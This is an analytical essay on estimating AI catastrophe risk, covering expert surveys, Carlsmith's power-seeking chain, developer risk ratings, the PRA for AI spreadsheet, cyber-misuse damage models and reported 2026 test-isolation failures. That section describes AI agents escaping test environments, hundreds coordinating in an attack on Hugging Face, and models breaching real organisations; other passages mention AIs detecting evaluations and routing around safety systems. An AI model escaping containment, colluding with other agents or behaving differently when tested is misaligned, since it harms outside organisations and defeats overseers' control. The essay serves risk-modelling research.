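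Surveys use fixed wording, but that wording affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One group gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Another group, asked only about cases in which humans could not control the AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. The respondents probably had no settled probability in mind and responded to the phrasing.

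In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters had months to argue about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 and still disagreed. AI specialists gave a median probability of 3%, while superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting short-term events, gave 0.38%. Waiting until 2100 will provide little evidence about which figure was better, because people can compare them only if humanity survives, and survival is likely under both. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should, if humanity survives, give the superforecasters' figure a probability of 50.7%.

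A few people derive their probability in steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), multiplied six probabilities for the period to 2070, each conditional on the earlier ones:

- Building advanced AI agents that can plan becomes feasible: 65%
- People have strong incentives to build them: 80%
- Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that people still want to use: 40%
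- Some of them seek power in ways that do great damage: 65%
- They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity: 40%
- This is an existential catastrophe: 95%

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's steps gives about 5%. Adding ten percentage points to every step, up to a maximum of 100%, raises the result to 13%, and subtracting ten points lowers it to 1.6%. Few people could justify choosing 40% over 50% for a step, so the derivation supports a range at least that wide. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. His list is still more useful to a critic than the 5% figure alone, because the critic can dispute one step and recalculate.

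### Developers' verbal ratings

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In September it rated the same risk as "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. The ratings show that Anthropic thought the risk had risen, but not by how much. The change could be from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, or from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The ratings also don't specify whether the risk is per year or over the whole time people use the model.

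A developer that describes a risk only as "low" avoids the false precision of NASA's table, which turned "remote" into 1 in 100,000, but makes its claim very hard to refute. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) make this point about words such as "significantly" in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage from cyberattacks tenfold and the yearly figures stay flat, reviewers know that something was wrong with the model, but no yearly figure could contradict a rating of "low".

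To Anthropic's credit, its rating got worse from one model to the next, whereas NASA's managers kept the same number while the booster seals eroded. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and a worse rating can reduce a company's sales or delay its work. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend independent evaluators in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts. They add that organisations that provide services to a developer should not audit its models.

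Many developers' safety frameworks set a threshold for what a model can do instead of estimating risk. If testing shows that a model has crossed the threshold, the framework requires safeguards. Like NASA's Criticality 1 category, such a threshold does not take likelihood into account.

### The "PRA for AI" framework

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose "PRA for AI", a method for assessing a whole AI system. They provide it as a spreadsheet, which was in early user testing when they described it.

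The assessors first record the system's version, their access to it, and the period their probabilities will cover, such as one year. They then work through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they imagine it at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm an AI could cause by doing something dangerous well or by failing at something useful.

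Next they turn each danger into a chain of events. They can work forward from a capability, as in an event tree, or backward from a harm, as in a fault tree. A simple chain has three links:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Suppose the danger is an attack that shuts down hospital computers across a country. The assessors give the capability a 30% chance of existing, misuse a 2% chance, and serious harm a 5% chance. The product is 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300. They can use test results as evidence for one of these probabilities. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, for example, the assessors would consider how closely the test resembled real misuse before using that figure.

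The assessors do not report 1 in 3,300. They place it in a band, here 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and choose one of six levels of severity. A table then converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. These are the results for two of the nine likelihood bands:

| Severity | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Risk level at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Risk level at 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
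|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 2 | 0 |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 3 | 0 |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 4 | 1 |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 5 | 3 |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 6 | 4 |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | 8 | 6 |

If the hospital attack would kill 1,000 people, it scores 4. If all three probabilities tripled, their product would be 27 times as high, about 1 in 120, but the score would rise only to 5. Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands because assessors of unprecedented events can't defend an exact figure.

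The bands also hide large differences. A risk level of 6 can describe a scenario with about 5 expected deaths or one with 500,000. The scale also has no band for probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. An assessor who put the chance of a global catastrophe at 1 in a billion would have to choose the band above or below, and report a risk level of either 6 or 0.

The severity scale appears to contain a mistake. Levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 all equate one death with $10 million of damage. By that rule, level 4 should begin at $400 billion, not $40 billion, so an accident that cost $100 billion would score one level too high. An outsider can find this mistake in minutes because the table is public.

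The framework's method of combining results introduces errors in both directions. When assessors disagree, they keep the highest estimate that survives discussion, which biases each scenario upwards. The report card then shows the highest risk level among the scenarios instead of adding them up, which understates the total risk. Ten different attacks that each have a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing severe harm have a combined chance of about 1 in 330, which would score 5, but the report card would show 4. NASA's rating of a single booster fracture similarly did not account for the combined risk of multiple scenarios.

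### From benchmark scores to yearly damage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ask a narrower question: how much would AI increase the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack? Most of the authors who built the method work at SaferAI, a research organisation. For each kind of attack they multiply four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × P(an attack succeeds) × damage per success

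An attacker has to complete a series of steps to succeed, such as getting into a network and moving through it. The analysts take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and multiply the probabilities of success at each one. They first use police, government and industry data to estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, then estimate each factor again for attackers with AI.

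Invented figures show how the effects of AI compound:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 100 | 150 |
| Attacks per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of completing each of five steps | 50% | 60% |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| Damage per successful attack | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Yearly damage | $25 million | $140 million |

The number of groups and the number of attacks each rise by 50%, and each step becomes 20% more likely to succeed. Together, these changes increase the damage more than fivefold.

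The "with AI" column depends on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The analysts ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. They asked experts to estimate each factor assuming that attackers used an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

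Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists approached took part. They considered one scenario, in which fairly skilled criminals break into a small company, lock its files and threaten to publish them. The scenario has ten factors, each assessed at five levels of difficulty, so each expert faced up to 50 questions. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their answers at a workshop and then revised them. A computer then repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew values from that expert's ranges, and multiplied them to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

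There were too few human experts to cover all nine scenarios, so the analysts also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary specialists. On the scenario that the humans had considered, the AI's probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the added damage was more than ten times the AI's. Multiplying estimates can easily produce such gaps, since three quantities that are each 70% too low give a product that is too low by a factor of 37.

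Using an AI as the estimator is also somewhat circular. Claude Sonnet 4.5's own Cybench score helped define the "state of the art" whose risk it then estimated. Jackson and colleagues warn that this problem could grow if more capable systems recognise when people are evaluating AI and bias their answers.

The human estimates also had problems. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's average acknowledged this by giving a wide range, but others did not. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend training experts to calibrate their probabilities and using varied panels so that individual biases average out.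 But experts have few outcomes to learn from in this area.

In the models, AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the analysts had selected only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers. They also assumed that attackers had full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, which raises the estimates. On the other hand, they left out every attack outside the nine scenarios and any harm they could not express in dollars.

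Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They hope experts will use the published estimates to find where they disagree, as Teledyne's analysts did with Wiggins's booster failure rates.

### Dependence between the steps

Most current AI risk models treat their factors as independent, and according to Jackson and colleagues they rarely justify doing so. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from security programs. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if one underlying ability decides all five. General Electric's first scram figure also wrongly assumed independence.

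Murray and Quarks's model does better than simple multiplication. It uses experts' estimates of how likely each step is if the previous one has succeeded, and ties those estimates to a shared benchmark score. But the number of possible links between pairs of factors grows quickly, from 10 for five factors to 45 for ten, and experts who struggle to estimate one factor are unlikely to know how 45 pairs vary together. Jackson and colleagues therefore see a case for simpler models, and warn that extra detail can give a "false sense of accuracy" when data are poor.

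They also describe many current estimates as lower bounds, because analysts can model only some of the ways AI could cause harm. A lower bound can help someone compare two safeguards, but showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound.

### Tolerances from aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Murray and Barrett, in their methodology paper, and Wisakanto and colleagues both cite this limit as a precedent for setting numerical limits on AI.

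A tolerance is a decision about how much risk to accept, so it does not show how much risk there is. An AI developer could repeat Silveira's mistake by adopting a limit of 1 in a billion and then describing its system as built to that standard.

The unit of exposure is also harder to choose for AI. An hour of flight puts one aircraft at risk, but a single AI model can hold millions of conversations at once. If a service handled a billion conversations a day and each had a 1 in a billion chance of causing a disaster, there would be one disaster a day on average. A yearly limit for the whole service would avoid this problem, but testing could hardly confirm a very low one. By the 3/*n* rule, verifying even a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year would take 3,000 years without a disaster.

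Existing laws mostly specify how bad an event must be but not how likely it may be. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Murray and Barrett suggest claims of the form "there is an X% chance of more than $Y in yearly damage", which a regulator could compare with a limit. This comparison would require much firmer estimates than their colleagues have produced for cyberattacks.

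### Measurements that depend on the scoring

Measurements of AI systems can be as uncertain as expert judgments. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's result in 2026 was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule.

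The highest of METR's three results is about 25 times the lowest. An analyst who used one of them in a risk model would carry that difference into the result, and an uncertainty band calculated under one scoring rule would not show it. WASH-1400's control-rod figure similarly did not show its uncertainty. The three results are more useful together than any one alone because they show how much the estimate depends on the scoring rule.

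Benchmarks also become less useful as AI improves. In May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench puzzles, and by the autumn of 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half. Once a model solves all of them, the benchmark can't measure further progress. A risk model tied to the benchmark would then produce the same risk estimate for every later system.

An AI may also behave differently when it detects a test. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no dangerous behaviour, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% per test. This limit applies to ordinary use only if the AI behaves the same way there. The relays at Kahl also passed their tests before failing in service, though they had no way to detect a test.

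Wisakanto and colleagues point out that tests of an AI's abilities generally set a lower bound on what it can do. If testers fail to get a model to do something dangerous, the model may be unable to do it, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask.

### The isolation failures of 2026

Developers test AI systems for dangerous abilities in environments that are supposed to have no route to the outside world. In 2026 this isolation failed at several companies. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations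 during misconfigured tests.

These incidents are strong evidence against treating AI agents as independent. If each of the 1,200 agents had a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of joining an attack, about one would have joined. Only a shared cause could plausibly make 700 join at once, as with the 76 control rods that stuck at Browns Ferry. Copies of the same model have the same training, and these copies could also communicate.

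Two of the companies where isolation failed had used the same contractor. This suggests a common cause, such as an error the contractor repeated, though the two companies could have made separate mistakes. If the cause was shared, a count of incidents overstates how many different things went wrong. A shared cause would also mean that companies hiring the same specialist firm can spread one weakness across an industry, as the relay manufacturer's faulty coating reached both Kahl and Monticello.

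AI analysts could try a version of Oak Ridge's precursor study of reactors. Suppose that a company runs 10,000 tests of an AI in isolation and the AI gets out in three of them. The probability that the isolation fails is then about 1 in 3,300 per test, with a 90% range from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,300. Like Ullian's count of rocket failures, this would be a measured rate, and a risk model could use it for one step in a chain of events.

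Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation for 2026, because public reports list failures but don't give a complete count of tests. Oak Ridge, by contrast, had reports that plant owners were required to file, and it knew how long the reactors had run. Jackson and colleagues report that AI near misses are poorly documented and that incident databases often omit which abilities the AI used. They recommend a confidential reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation, with legal protection for companies that report in good faith.

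Even with full reporting, estimating how likely an escape is to lead to a catastrophe would be mostly guesswork. Oak Ridge could use pump and valve data to estimate how likely a plant's remaining defences were to fail. For an AI that has left its test environment, the remaining defences include other companies' security, its operators' attention, and the limits of its own abilities and aims. If these would all fail one time in 100, the invented rate implies one catastrophe in 330,000 tests; if they would all fail one time in a million, it implies one in 3.3 billion. The incidents provide little evidence for choosing between these figures.

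These incidents can therefore serve as precursor data for failures of isolation, but not yet for catastrophe. Companies will also argue, as the reactor industry did about Kahl, that they have fixed the faults and that the incidents no longer count. The argument deserves some weight here, because test environments are new and probably still have many faults that occur often. But the systems under test are becoming more capable, so an environment that contained last year's model may not contain the next one.

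### Whether the reactor analogy holds

Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from WASH-1400 because it showed that analysts could divide a complex failure into smaller events and estimate each one. They also argue that the method fits AI poorly, partly because reactor analysts could list most of the ways a reactor might fail, while a general-purpose AI works in settings that nobody can list in advance.

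Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI does not divide into parts with known failure rates. An analyst can look up how often a pump fails to start, but no part of a neural network has a comparable record. Developers also retrain their models every few months, so a failure rate measured on one version may not apply to the next. Unlike a pump, an AI with a goal might search for a way around the safety system, and human attackers certainly will. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing an AI's risks to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

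AI systems do differ from reactors, but the difference is easy to overstate. WASH-1400 also had little operating experience to draw on, its list of failures was less complete than it seemed, and the operators at Three Mile Island did things its fault trees did not include. The method still identified important dangers.

The analogy works better for some hazards than for others. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so analysts can estimate how often criminals attacked and how much the attacks cost before AI gave them much help. That record is becoming harder to extend, because criminals now use AI in ways that investigators may not notice. For biological weapons, the absence of recent attacks at least sets an upper limit on the past rate. There is no past rate for an AI escaping human control, and no agreed list of the steps that would lead to it, so a model of that risk consists almost entirely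 of judgment.

Experiments can replace some of that judgment. In an uplift study, researchers give only some volunteers access to an AI, then compare how well the two groups complete a task. This measures one step in a risk model, just as pump tests measured one branch of a fault tree. Jackson and colleagues regard such partial checks as an underused way to validate risk models. They also suggest building several models on different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, and a regulator could act on that shared result. The result would be weaker evidence if both models had omitted the same hazard.

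### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the use of such figures in government. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a probability can come from counting similar events, as insurers do with car crashes; from a well-tested theory, like the one astronomers use to calculate the paths of asteroids; or from someone's judgment. Human extinction by AI has no similar past events and no such theory, so any estimate rests on judgment. Nobody can show that forecasters are good at judging events of this kind, because that would require a track record across many such events. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a government needs reasons that citizens who disagree can examine, which a forecaster's intuition does not provide.

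The argument is strongest against a single probability of extinction. It is supported by the eightfold gap between specialists and superforecasters, and by the survey in which a narrower event seemed more likely than a broader one. The argument is weaker against models of particular harms, such as cyberattacks, because past attacks are on record and Murray and Quarks give reasons for their estimates that a sceptic can examine factor by factor.

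Later work on risk models partly answers the objection. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) argue that for the worst outcomes a precise probability matters little, because even a small chance implies great expected harm. This is true when deciding whether to pay any attention to a risk, but not when a government has to decide how much to spend or forbid. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths, while a 1 in 10 million chance means 800. Policies that make sense for the first figure may not for the second.

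Jackson and colleagues (2026) respond to the lack of a track record by noting that the models are meant to help prevent the events that would validate them. They do not claim that this makes the models accurate, and they propose weaker checks, such as whether a result holds under reasonable changes to the inputs. They would also require different evidence for different uses. A rough model may be good enough for deciding which safeguard to improve first, but not for certifying that a risk is below a legal limit.

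Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize people who cite high probabilities to justify restrictions on AI, but their objection applies equally to low ones. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, or at one in a million, has to explain why it is not 1%. The shuttle's managers could not have given a similar explanation for their estimate. Doubt about the underlying argument lowers the high figure and raises the low one. By Ord and colleagues' formula, someone who calculates a 50% risk, gives the calculation an even chance of being sound, and would estimate 1% if it were unsound should give a figure of about 25%.

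The same standard applies to claims without numbers. A government that ignores Amodei's 25% because he did not derive it has no better reason to rely on a developer's description of a risk as "very low", unless the developer publishes evidence that others can check. A government does not need to agree on the probability of a catastrophe before it funds uplift studies or requires companies to report failures of isolation. Both measures would be worth having whether the true figure were 10% or 0.1%, and both would produce some of the data that the present estimates lack.
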